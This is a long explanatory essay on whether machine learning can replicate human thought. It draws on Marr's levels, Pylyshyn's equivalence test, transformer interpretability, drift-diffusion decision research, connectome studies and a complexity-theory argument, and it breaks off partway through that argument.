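# Whether Machine Learning Can Replicate Human Thought, and What Interpretability Can Show About It

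## What does it mean to say that a machine replicates human thought?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Its main tool is the neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units until the network produces the right outputs. Language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, train mostly by predicting text, and they can now hold conversations, write software and solve hard mathematical problems. Philosophers have long debated whether machines can think the way people do, and two fields have made parts of that question testable. Cognitive science has studied the mind as a system that processes information since the middle of the twentieth century. Interpretability, a much younger field,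 tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

### The argument and its parts

A common argument says that machine learning cannot replicate human thought because scientists do not know how human thought works. James Fodor, then a doctoral candidate in cognitive neuroscience at the University of Melbourne, gave a careful version in TNW's *Neural networks don’t work like the human brain because they ‘learn’ differently* (2022), a reprint of an essay for The Conversation. Fodor's evidence is mostly about learning. Neural networks train by backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the network and corrects each connection a little, and Fodor reports that neuroscientists widely agree brains cannot do this. GPT-3, a language model of the time, trained on 400 billion words, which would take a person about 5,000 years to read at 150 words a minute (Fodor's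 figure of nearly 4,000 is too low). People learn from far less, and they build structured concepts. The concept of a banana, for example, includes its shape, its colour, the fact that it is a fruit and how to hold one. Fodor knew of no evidence that AI systems form concepts like that. Fodor concludes that much remains unknown about how humans reason, and that many researchers expect to need more fundamental insight into the brain before anyone builds a machine that truly thinks.

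In *Can artificial intelligence reach human thought?*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, the University of Cambridge mathematician Athanassios Fokas (2023) asks how AI can reach human thought while it ignores the body, the differences between the brain's two hemispheres, and the glia, cells that surround the neurons and signal more slowly than they do. According to a summary of the article on the news site SciTechDaily, computation covers a small part of conscious thinking, which is itself a small part of cognition. Fokas also objects that a tester would have to check a machine against every conceivable human goal.

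People still make this argument. In The Star's *The human brain doesn’t learn, think or recall like an AI* (2025), a cognitive neuroscience researcher objected to a remark by Jensen Huang, the founder of the chip maker Nvidia, that programming an AI resembles programming a person. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb, who says nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". In the same article, the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris is untroubled by the difference and thinks AI research is finding new routes to intelligence.

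The argument treats three claims as one. The first is a scientific claim that nobody has found the mechanism of human thought, the second is an engineering claim that nobody can copy what nobody understands, and the third is that today's models do not think as people do. Each needs different evidence. Experiments on people bear on the scientific claim. The engineering claim is a general principle about making things, so a single working copy of something its makers did not understand would refute it. Testing the third claim requires comparing particular models with particular people on the same task.

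Whether science understands how people think and whether a machine replicates that thinking are separate questions. Even if science is ignorant of how people think, training on an enormous record of human writing might produce a similar mechanism without anyone having designed it. And if someone published the complete mechanism of human thought tomorrow, current models might still turn out to work in some other way.

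Saying that a model's steps differ from a person's requires knowing something about the person's steps. Fodor can consistently claim a difference because he claims only partial ignorance, and he adds that what scientists do know points to large differences. The blunter popular argument, that nobody knows how people think and so machines don't think like people, fails because if the mechanism of human thought is unknown, nobody can yet tell whether machines share it.

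A companion claim, older than the current models, is that neural networks are just as opaque. Davide Castelvecchi's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, October 2016) quotes the computer scientist Jeff Clune as saying of networks that "we are no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain". Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that computer scientists "have created systems that they do not understand". This claim weakens the first argument, although people often add it as support. Someone who holds that we understand neither brains nor networks has no grounds for saying that they work differently.

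### What, how, and in what material

"How does it work?" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing them up. The standard way of separating them comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) complained that neuroscience had learned to describe cells without explaining what they were for. Finding the fabled "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, would show that the cell exists but wouldn't explain why the brain has one or how the brain builds it out of simpler cells.

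Marr illustrates his three levels of explanation with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. It adds because addition meets four conditions that shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and the procedure it uses to add them. Most registers use decimal digits, add from the right and carry when a sum passes 9. Roman numerals would need a different procedure. The implementation level covers the physical material that carries out the algorithm, such as gears or transistors. A child who adds from right to left may be following exactly the same algorithm as the register, implemented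 in a brain. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe using the usual algorithm.

In Marr's scheme, Cobb's remark about wiring and Fokas's about glia concern the material, and they aren't enough to settle anything about the steps. They still matter, because the levels constrain one another. Marr pointed out that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, so a procedure that suits one may suit the other badly. Fokas can fairly say that slow signalling through the glia affects learning and memory, and therefore the steps too. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, splits Marr's bottom level into three for a related reason. "Implementation" could mean a system's physical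 causal structure, the functions of a living organism, or the organism's coupling to its surroundings, and these are quite different things.

Marr's levels also show where language models are opaque. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, observe that engineers understand the computer chips very well, that the software specifies every multiplication, and that the developers chose the training objective. Yet nobody could have predicted the models' abilities from this knowledge. It leaves out the middle level, the procedure that billions of automatically adjusted numbers carry out. The question about human thought is also most interesting at that level.

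### The same answers by different steps

"Replicate" can mean either of two things, which the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished in *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. A machine that is weakly equivalent to people matches their behaviour, giving the same answers, errors or choices. Two systems are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, running on the same basic operations. A strongly equivalent machine also matches the process, reaching its answers by the same steps as people.

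Sorting cards illustrates the difference. One way to sort eight shuffled, numbered cards, called selection sort, is to find the lowest card and set it aside, then find the lowest of the remaining seven, and so on. Finding the lowest of eight cards takes seven comparisons, finding the lowest of seven takes six, and the total is 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28.

Merge sort first splits the eight cards into four pairs and orders each pair, which takes four comparisons. It then merges the pairs into two ordered piles of four, and those into one pile of eight. It merges two piles by repeatedly comparing their top cards and taking the lower one. Each comparison places at least one card and the last card needs none, so merging piles that hold *n* cards in total takes at most *n* − 1 comparisons. *Merge Sort*, a page of lecture notes from Pomona College, gives this rule. Sorting all eight cards therefore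 takes at most 4 + 3 + 3 + 7 = 17 comparisons.

Selection sort and merge sort produce the same finished row, so someone who sees only the result can't tell which method was used. Timing helps, but one measurement isn't enough, because a quick person using selection sort might beat a slow one using merge sort. An observer can tell the methods apart by measuring how the work grows as the row gets longer.

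| Cards | Selection sort, comparisons | Merge sort, comparisons at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 28 | 17 |
| 16 | 120 | 49 |
| 32 | 496 | 129 |

Going from eight cards to sixteen multiplies the number of comparisons in selection sort by more than four and the maximum number in merge sort by less than three, however fast the sorter is. Selection sort makes 28 comparisons on eight cards in any starting order, while merge sort can finish in as few as 12 if the cards are already in order.

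Pylyshyn proposed a test of strong equivalence, which two programs pass if the time or effort they need varies in the same way with every property of the input. One program may do in a single operation what the other does in five, provided that those five always take the same time or effort. If their time grew with the length of the input, the programs would fail. Passing is necessary for strong equivalence but does not guarantee it. Experiments on people use reaction time as a proxy for the number of steps. A model that just printed an answer together with a plausible reaction time would not satisfy Pylyshyn, since the time has to result from how the model does the work.

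Other evidence comes from the intermediate steps of a process. After three rounds, a selection sort has put the three lowest cards in order and left the rest jumbled, while a merge sort has two ordered piles of four just before its last merge. Psychologists get similar evidence by asking people to think aloud while they solve a problem, although Pylyshyn warned that people leave out steps and sometimes make up a rationale afterwards. Errors are also informative because, as Marr noted, different algorithms fail in very different ways under pressure. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio found this in their work on depth perception. Their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes addressed the right problem, but evidence from human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it.

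Some theorists think that behaviour can never settle such questions, since two models may fit all of it equally well. Pylyshyn replied that this is true of every science. An ingenious enough set of physical laws could fit every observation to a flat earth, yet nobody concludes that the shape of the earth is unknowable. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises a harder objection, that neither timings nor verbal reports can help choose between models of thought unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state, so the procedures and the brain have to be studied together. The card example gives some support to both sides, because counting comparisons rules out selection sort but does not distinguish merge sort from other methods that need a similar number.

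A neural network can match human behaviour through the wrong process. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network by example to steer a Humvee. On ordinary roads it steered much as a driver would, but at a bridge it swerved and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. According to Scientific American, he tested the network with many different images and found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, so it stopped steering like a driver where the grass ended.

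A more recent example is OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Ku and colleagues attribute this difference to 30 appearing more often in written text. A person who counts one letter at a time has no such preference for round numbers. The errors show that GPT-4 was not simply counting, but they don't show what it was doing instead.

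### Inside a language model

To find out what a network is doing, one has to know its parts. Current language models are transformers, a layered design from 2017. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". It then assigns each token its own list of numbers, often thousands long, that roughly encodes what the token might mean.

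The lists pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. For every position in the text it computes a score for that position and each earlier one, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends in numbers from those positions in those proportions. If "bat" follows "baseball", attention can shift the list for "bat" towards sport and away from animals. The other part of the layer consists of neurons, which work on one position at a time. A neuron multiplies each number it reads by a weight, adds the products and puts the total through a simple function *f*:

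activation = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … )

The *x*'s are the numbers coming in and the *w*'s are the weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network produces while it processes a particular input, so they change with every sentence.

Each of a layer's two parts adds its result to the list it reads, and the next part reads the sum. This running list, one for each token position, is called the residual stream. Because every layer reads from it and adds to it, a result from an early layer can stay available to a much later one. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

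The weights begin as random numbers. In the first and longest stage of training, the network predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and backpropagation adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, which may be scored by human raters or, for mathematics and code, by an automatic check, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Every token of the working goes back in as input, so a long chain gives the model many more passes through its layers than a direct answer would. The chain looks much like a person thinking aloud, and Pylyshyn's caution about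 think-aloud reports applies to it as well.

This account outlines all of the machinery, but it does not explain how a model solves any particular problem. Interpretability researchers try to explain that by studying units larger than a single weight. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers take to stand for one concept or property, such as baseball. Sometimes a single neuron is enough to identify a feature, but more often the pattern spreads over many neurons, each of which takes part in other patterns too. This may be because networks overlap their features to store more of them than they have neurons, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Finding one is like finding the step in the card sort where two piles merge.

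Marr's warning about the grandmother cell applies to all of these. A pattern that appears whenever the text mentions baseball may have no effect on the model's answer. Researchers therefore intervene by changing an activation and observing what happens to the output. If weakening the supposed baseball feature makes the model treat the "bat" in a sentence about baseball as an animal, that is evidence that the model was using the feature to interpret the word. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run this test on any activation in the network, as often as they like, which nobody can do with the neurons of a person who is thinking.

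## How much do scientists know about how people think?

Scientists study human thought through choices, reaction times, brain scans and the effects of brain injuries. Most of their direct recordings of neurons come from animals that have learned simplified versions of human tasks. They understand some kinds of thinking better than others. They can describe a quick choice between two options with an equation and find brain activity that roughly matches it, but they have several rival theories of how people follow a chain of reasoning, each of which explains some of what people do.

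### A simple decision, step by step

In one of the most common laboratory tasks, a person or an animal watches a cloud of moving dots. Some of the dots drift together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random, and the viewer reports which way the group is drifting. Experimenters make the choice harder by reducing the share of dots that move together.

The leading account of how people make simple choices between two options is the drift-diffusion model. It grew out of a statistical test for deciding when enough data has been collected to draw a reliable conclusion, which George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed independently during the Second World War. Psychologists later found that a version of the test describes how accurate people are and how long they take to choose (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*).

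The model keeps a running total, *x*, which starts at zero. Evidence for rightward motion pushes the total up and evidence for leftward motion pushes it down. Over each short stretch of time *dt*, the total changes by

*dx* = *v* *dt* + *s* *dW*

The drift *v* is the average evidence per second. The term *dW* is a random jolt that averages zero, and the noise *s* sets the size of the jolts. If the total reaches a bound at +*a*, the viewer chooses right, and if it reaches −*a*, the viewer chooses left. The reaction time is the time the total takes to reach a bound plus the time the viewer needs to see the dots and make the movement. Because of the noise, the total fluctuates and sometimes reaches the wrong bound.

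Suppose the dots really are moving right. Two formulas then give the share of correct choices and the average time they take:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) · tanh(*av*/*s*²)

Here exp(*y*) is 2.718 raised to the power *y*, and the function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.

The accuracy formula comes from the odds. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, then when the total is *x*, rightward motion is exp(2*vx*/*s*²) times as probable as leftward motion of the same strength. The viewer always chooses rightward motion when the total reaches *a*, so the odds are the same for every such choice. With *v*, *s* and *a* all equal to 1, those odds are about 7.4 to 1, which gives an accuracy of 7.4/8.4, or 88%.

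The total climbs by *v* per second on average, so the mean decision time equals the mean final total divided by *v*, which gives the time formula. In the same example, the final total is +1 on 88% of trials and −1 on the other 12%, which averages 0.76. Dividing by a drift of 1 gives a mean time of 0.76 seconds. Moving the bound out to 2 raises accuracy to 98% and the mean time to 1.93 seconds.

The table gives the values of both formulas for other strengths of evidence, with the noise set to 1. The top row is the limiting case of no evidence, which Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016) cover in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*. In that case the viewer is guessing, and the mean time is *a*²/*s*².

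| Drift *v* | Bound of 1 | Bound of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% correct, 1.00 s | 50% correct, 4.00 s |
| 0.5 | 73% correct, 0.92 s | 88% correct, 3.05 s |
| 1 | 88% correct, 0.76 s | 98% correct, 1.93 s |
| 2 | 98% correct, 0.48 s | over 99.9% correct, 1.00 s |

Stronger evidence makes choices faster and more accurate, while a wider bound makes them slower but more accurate. The model therefore separates how hard a choice is from how cautious the chooser is. Accuracy alone can't do this, because someone who gets 88% right may be seeing clear evidence and deciding quickly, or seeing evidence half as strong and taking four times as long to decide. Bogacz and colleagues warn that experimenters who try to change a task's difficulty may only be changing where people put their bounds.

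The model also explains why reaction times cluster at the short end, with a long tail of slow responses. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* (Zhang, 2012) lists its uses beyond moving dots, including retrieving memories, identifying letters and judging whether a string of letters is a word. The model also offers an answer at Marr's top level, the question of why the mind should work this way, because it needs the least time on average of all rules with a given error rate.

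If the total starts midway between the bounds, the formulas of Srivastava and colleagues imply that the model's wrong answers take as long on average as its right ones. In real choices the two times often differ, and *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference*, a comparison of humans and rats, found that the basic model fits neither species. Researchers address this by letting the drift or the starting point vary from trial to trial. A variable drift makes errors slower than correct answers, and a variable starting point makes them faster. The modified model fits much better, though some of the improvement is expected from adding adjustable numbers.

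Behaviour also isn't enough to determine how neurons are connected. Bogacz and colleagues compared drift-diffusion with five other models. In some of these, two groups of neurons collect evidence for the two options and suppress each other. In another, both groups excite a shared pool of cells that suppresses them in return. With suitable settings, all five become equivalent to drift-diffusion except a race model, in which each option gathers its own evidence and ignores the other's. Researchers can therefore use choices and reaction times as evidence against a pure race, but not to determine which of the other circuits a brain contains.

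### Looking for the running total in the brain

When monkeys do the dot task, neurons in the middle temporal area, a part of the cortex that processes motion, fire noisily and follow the dots from moment to moment. In the lateral intraparietal area, another part of the cortex, which helps control eye movements, firing climbs gradually, and it climbs faster when more of the dots move together. According to Zhang, the firing rate there no longer depends on how strong the motion was by about 80 milliseconds before the monkey looks towards its chosen target. A running total would look like this if it climbed to the same bound at different speeds.

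But those curves are averages over many trials, and averaging removes the random part of the process. If firing jumped suddenly from low to high at a different moment on each trial, the average would also be a smooth ramp. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 parietal neurons at once in two monkeys and combined their firing into a single number that they could track during one decision. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare this to watching a whole flock of birds turn instead of one bird. On single trials, the number wandered up and down. Its spread across trials grew with time, and its early and late values were related almost as the mathematics of diffusion predicts. It also helped predict which way the monkey would choose and when.

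This strongly supports the model, but a single running total in the equations need not correspond to a single thing in the brain. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026), two monkeys learned to look at a neutral target as soon as they had decided, and to show which direction they had chosen only later. One drift-diffusion process fitted both the choices and their timing, much better than a model in which the monkeys stopped at a preset deadline. Yet among 3,566 neurons, one group signaled when the decision ended and a largely separate group signaled what it was. Fluctuations in the second group predicted later fluctuations in the first, so the two were coordinated. An earlier paper, *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference* (So and Shadlen, 2022), found that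 when an eye movement interrupts a decision, the active neurons pass the unfinished decision on to the neurons that will be active afterwards.

Results from rats depart further from the drift-diffusion model. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) had rats listen to clicks from the left and the right and turn towards the side with more. They recorded from six regions at the front of the brain and beneath it, then used a machine-learning method to work out how the activity evolved, without assuming drift-diffusion or a similar process. At first the clicks drove the activity. Later the brain's internal dynamics drove it in a different direction. Three earlier hypotheses, including a direct neural version of drift-diffusion, fitted the recordings less well. The new account still includes a bound, as drift-diffusion does.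 The researchers estimated when the rat committed to a choice on each trial from neural activity alone, and clicks after that moment no longer affected the choice.

Neural firing that mirrors a decision may be a by-product of it, so experimenters have stimulated and silenced neurons to test whether they affect decisions. Stimulating parietal neurons that favour one target gave monkeys a small bias towards it, with matching changes in response time. Silencing the area gave less consistent results. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, parietal firing resembled the accumulation of evidence and correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices, yet silencing the area did not impair their judgements. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, a study of four monkeys, did find impairments, but the animals compensated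 for them at two time scales. If other areas can take over the work, a null result from silencing one area is weak evidence about what that area normally does.

The bound seems to lie outside the parietal cortex. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements. Parietal firing then built up for longer before the monkey responded, reaching about 26 spikes a second instead of 21. One would expect this if the colliculus detects when the total is high enough and silencing part of it raised the total needed.

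In 2017 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same experiment on mice, called the neural basis of decisions "elusive". In *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues (2017) attributed this to the number of brain structures that probably take part. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) published the project's results in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. The map is based on recordings from 139 mice and 279 brain areas, according to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, which reuses the data. The experiment studies only a choice between two options that takes a second or two. Scientists know in outline how such a choice is made and can predict its results, but they still disagree about which neurons are responsible.

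### Memory, concepts and reasoning

Scientists partly understand working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a few seconds. When a monkey has to remember where a target flashed, some neurons in the parietal cortex keep firing through the delay. A neuron's own voltage fades within milliseconds, so something has to sustain the firing. In a widely used model, which Bogacz and colleagues also apply to decisions, neurons that represent the same thing keep the signal going by exciting one another. Researchers still dispute how much of a memory is held in continuous firing and how much in brief changes to the connections between cells. They also disagree about how the contents of working memory guide the rest of thinking. One prominent proposal is global workspace theory, which describes a small pool of information that the whole brain can use.

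Scientists also partly understand memory replay. As a rat runs along a track, different cells in its hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories, fire at different places. When the rat rests, the same cells often fire again in the same order, or sometimes in reverse, but many times faster. Interrupting the bursts of activity that contain these replays makes rats slower to learn a maze, so replay seems to contribute to learning. Brain scans show signs of something similar in people. It is less clear whether the brain uses replay to plan, to store what has happened, or both.

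Scientists still disagree about how the brain combines concepts into new thoughts. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts, so to tell them apart the brain must record who did what as well as activate *dog*, *bite* and *man*. Separate groups of neurons might stand for the biter and the bitten, the cells for *dog* might fire in step with the cells for *biter*, or each pairing might produce a new pattern. All three could work in principle, and no experiment has established which the brain uses for thoughts of any complexity. In The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, the MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher recalls telling undergraduates some years earlier that how neurons could hold the meaning of a sentence was a wide-open mystery. She is more confident that language and thought are separate in the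 brain, which she counts among the real lessons of the past twenty years. Some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logical puzzles. This rules out the theory that thinking is just silent speech, but it does not show what thinking is instead.

Psychologists have long studied reasoning with careful experiments, but they do not agree on the mechanism behind it. In the 1960s, Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards that show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4.

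Psychologists have several explanations of this mistake. One theory is that people reason with built-in rules. They can go directly from "if there is a vowel, there is an even number" and "here is a vowel" to "there is an even number", but they have no equally ready rule for reasoning backwards from an odd number. Another theory is that people picture the situation the rule describes, a vowel with an even number, and leave out the cases it doesn't mention. On a third account, people are looking for evidence rather than doing logic. They treat the rule as a claim about a world in which vowels and even numbers are both rare, where turning over the 4 is a sensible way to test it.

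All these accounts predict the usual mistake, so they are what Pylyshyn calls weakly equivalent on this puzzle. Because people's reports of their own reasoning are unreliable, experimenters distinguish between the accounts by changing the puzzle's content. Most people do well, for instance, when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, so the content affects how they reason. Cognitive scientists have had more success with narrow, well-defined tasks such as school algebra, where they have written programs that take many of the same steps as students and make many of the same mistakes. They have also had some success at Marr's top level. Bogacz and colleagues judge that models built by first working out the best solution to a problem have improved understanding of memory, categorisation and reasoning, though knowing the answer people are aiming for doesn't establish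 the steps they take to reach it.

### Why a wiring diagram is not an explanation

Scientists can see nearly every connection in the brains of some animals, though this may not be enough to explain how those brains work. Researchers published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and a map of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000, in 2024. In 2025 a consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, together with recordings of many of the same neurons responding to images.

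Forty years after the diagram of the worm's neural connections appeared, nobody can work out the worm's behaviour from it. This is partly because the diagram does not fully specify how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals in the surrounding fluid change its effect. But even a perfect diagram would not explain the behaviour. Biologists' best evidence for this comes from a computer chip.

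Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and reconstructed all of its 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough to simulate it running real games. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They had a complete wiring diagram, the state of every part at every moment and the freedom to change anything, which no neuroscientist has. They also knew the right answer, which is that a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic.

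They first disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neurologist might study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Each of those 385 does a small job in a circuit, such as adding two digits, that one game needs as it starts and another doesn't. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong because disabling it stops only that game.

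Other methods worked little better. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, just as a neuron in the visual cortex may respond to an edge, but none of them directly controlled brightness. Averaging the activity of whole regions produced rhythms that looked like brain waves but were a side effect of the computation. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. Statistical tests of which regions influence which found some true connections and missed others. A technique that compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few patterns did pick out two important parts of the machine, its clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But nobody could have worked out from these results that the chip fetches instructions and carries them out.

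Jonas and Kording admit that brains differ from chips in many ways, since neurons are noisier, slower and far more varied, and brains evolved rather than being designed. They argue that most of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand. A more serious limitation is that the experiment used only the opening moments of games. Jonas and Kording say that damaging the chip's parts would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single sum over and over. They were also testing a deliberately naive use of the methods, in which a researcher collects all the data and hopes that the analysis will reveal the structure.

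The dot task used in research on decisions isolates something close to a single operation. Psychologists had worked out from accuracy and reaction times what that operation might be before anyone looked for it in the parietal cortex. Steinemann and colleagues found that a small subset of neurons carries the running total, and they write that the usual analyses of population activity would miss this arrangement "absent a clear hypothesis". Wiring diagrams are also more useful when researchers have a clear hypothesis. Theorists had long proposed that a ring of neurons could keep track of which way an animal is facing, and the fly's brain turned out to contain a ring-shaped structure whose wiring and activity fit the proposal.

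### How far the claim holds

The claim that scientists lack insight into how people think is therefore false for some kinds of thinking but largely true for the kind people usually mean. Scientists can state a procedure for how people choose between two options, with numbers that they can check. Nobody can do the same for how people write an essay, change their mind in an argument or see the point of a joke. There is also no general theory that would extend the successes to these cases. The Transmitter reports that Grace Lindsay, a psychologist and data scientist at New York University, told colleagues at a 2023 workshop that neuroscience still lacks such a theory after more than a century. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an essay that imagines researchers trying to understand a computer much as Jonas and Kording later did, also says that the field keeps discovering effects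 faster than it can explain them.

Scientists can rule out a machine as a replica of human thought with only partial knowledge of how people think, because a single well-established fact about people is enough if the machine's procedure could not reproduce it. For two-way choices, the fact might be that accuracy rises as people take longer. For reasoning, it might be that people tend to choose the wrong card in Wason's puzzle. A program that applied the rules of logic perfectly would choose E and 7 every time, which would be good evidence that it does not reason as most people do.

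## Must we understand human thought before a machine can learn it?

People can make things they don't understand, so the common argument's engineering claim, that nobody can copy what nobody understands, is false as a general rule. Farmers bred wheat and dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out how it relieves pain.

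Children learn a human ability without understanding it. A child who grows up among English speakers ends up speaking like them, although no linguist has written a complete grammar of English and the child's parents couldn't state most of its rules. The child starts with a human brain, though, so this is weak evidence about machines. Evolution is a better example because it produced human thought itself, without understanding anything, by keeping the variations that left more offspring. But it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so its success doesn't show whether a company with a data centre could do the same.

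Training a neural network resembles evolution in that nobody chooses the weights by hand. In 2012 a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognised objects far better than earlier programs, although nobody had written down rules that reliably tell a dog from a cat. Language models can even hold conversations and write software, using procedures that their makers can't describe.

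The makers of a network know exactly how training works, but they don't need to know how the trained network works. In the same way, a dog breeder can choose which puppies to breed from without knowing how a dog works. Both need a way to tell better from worse and a way to make small changes in the better direction.

Not understanding human thought therefore does not in itself prevent a machine from learning it. The stronger arguments for a barrier concern other problems, such as the difficulty of learning from examples, the limits of formal proof or the nature of understanding.

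### Why a learner has to generalise

A machine that learns from examples can't succeed by memorising them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, different strings of 20 words, which is roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ sensible strings. A training text of ten trillion words contains at most 10¹³ strings of that length, so it could include at most one in ten million of the sensible ones.

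A model that responds sensibly to new sentences must have picked up regularities that carry over from the sentences it has seen. Older language models, called n-gram models, did this crudely by counting how often each short run of words occurred and using the counts to guess the next word. An n-gram model can't add whole numbers of arbitrary length, because the numbers can be longer than the fixed-length runs it counts.

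Finding regularities requires some assumption about what kind to expect. Suppose the answer to a question depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, which makes 2²⁰ cases, or about a million, and a learner has seen the answers to 1,000 of them. For any unseen case, exactly half of the rules that fit the examples give yes and half give no, so a learner that treats every rule as equally likely has learned nothing about the remaining cases. Now suppose the learner assumes the answer depends on just one of the facts. That leaves 40 possible rules, because the answer could match any of the 20 facts or be its opposite, and ten random examples will usually identify the right one. Machine learning researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias. A network's layout and the way it trains both supply one.

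A machine can also learn a pattern that works on a test without learning to follow the arguments in it. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a test in which a model reads a short argument and chooses which of two statements fits it. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model has to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony." BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human scores. Researchers then found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers, and when they rewrote the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

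### A proof that learning human behaviour takes too long

The most precise argument for a barrier comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much work a problem takes as it gets larger. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof that no method can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a realistic amount of time. They assume, in machine learning's favour, that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They also let an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, sample human behaviour without error or bias and use any learning method, present or future.

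Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. Van Rooij and colleagues write each situation as a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complex the situations are. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

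Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The margin *ε*(*n*) may be tiny, and it may shrink as situations grow more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. The chance that Ingenia's method succeeds may also be small, within the same limit.

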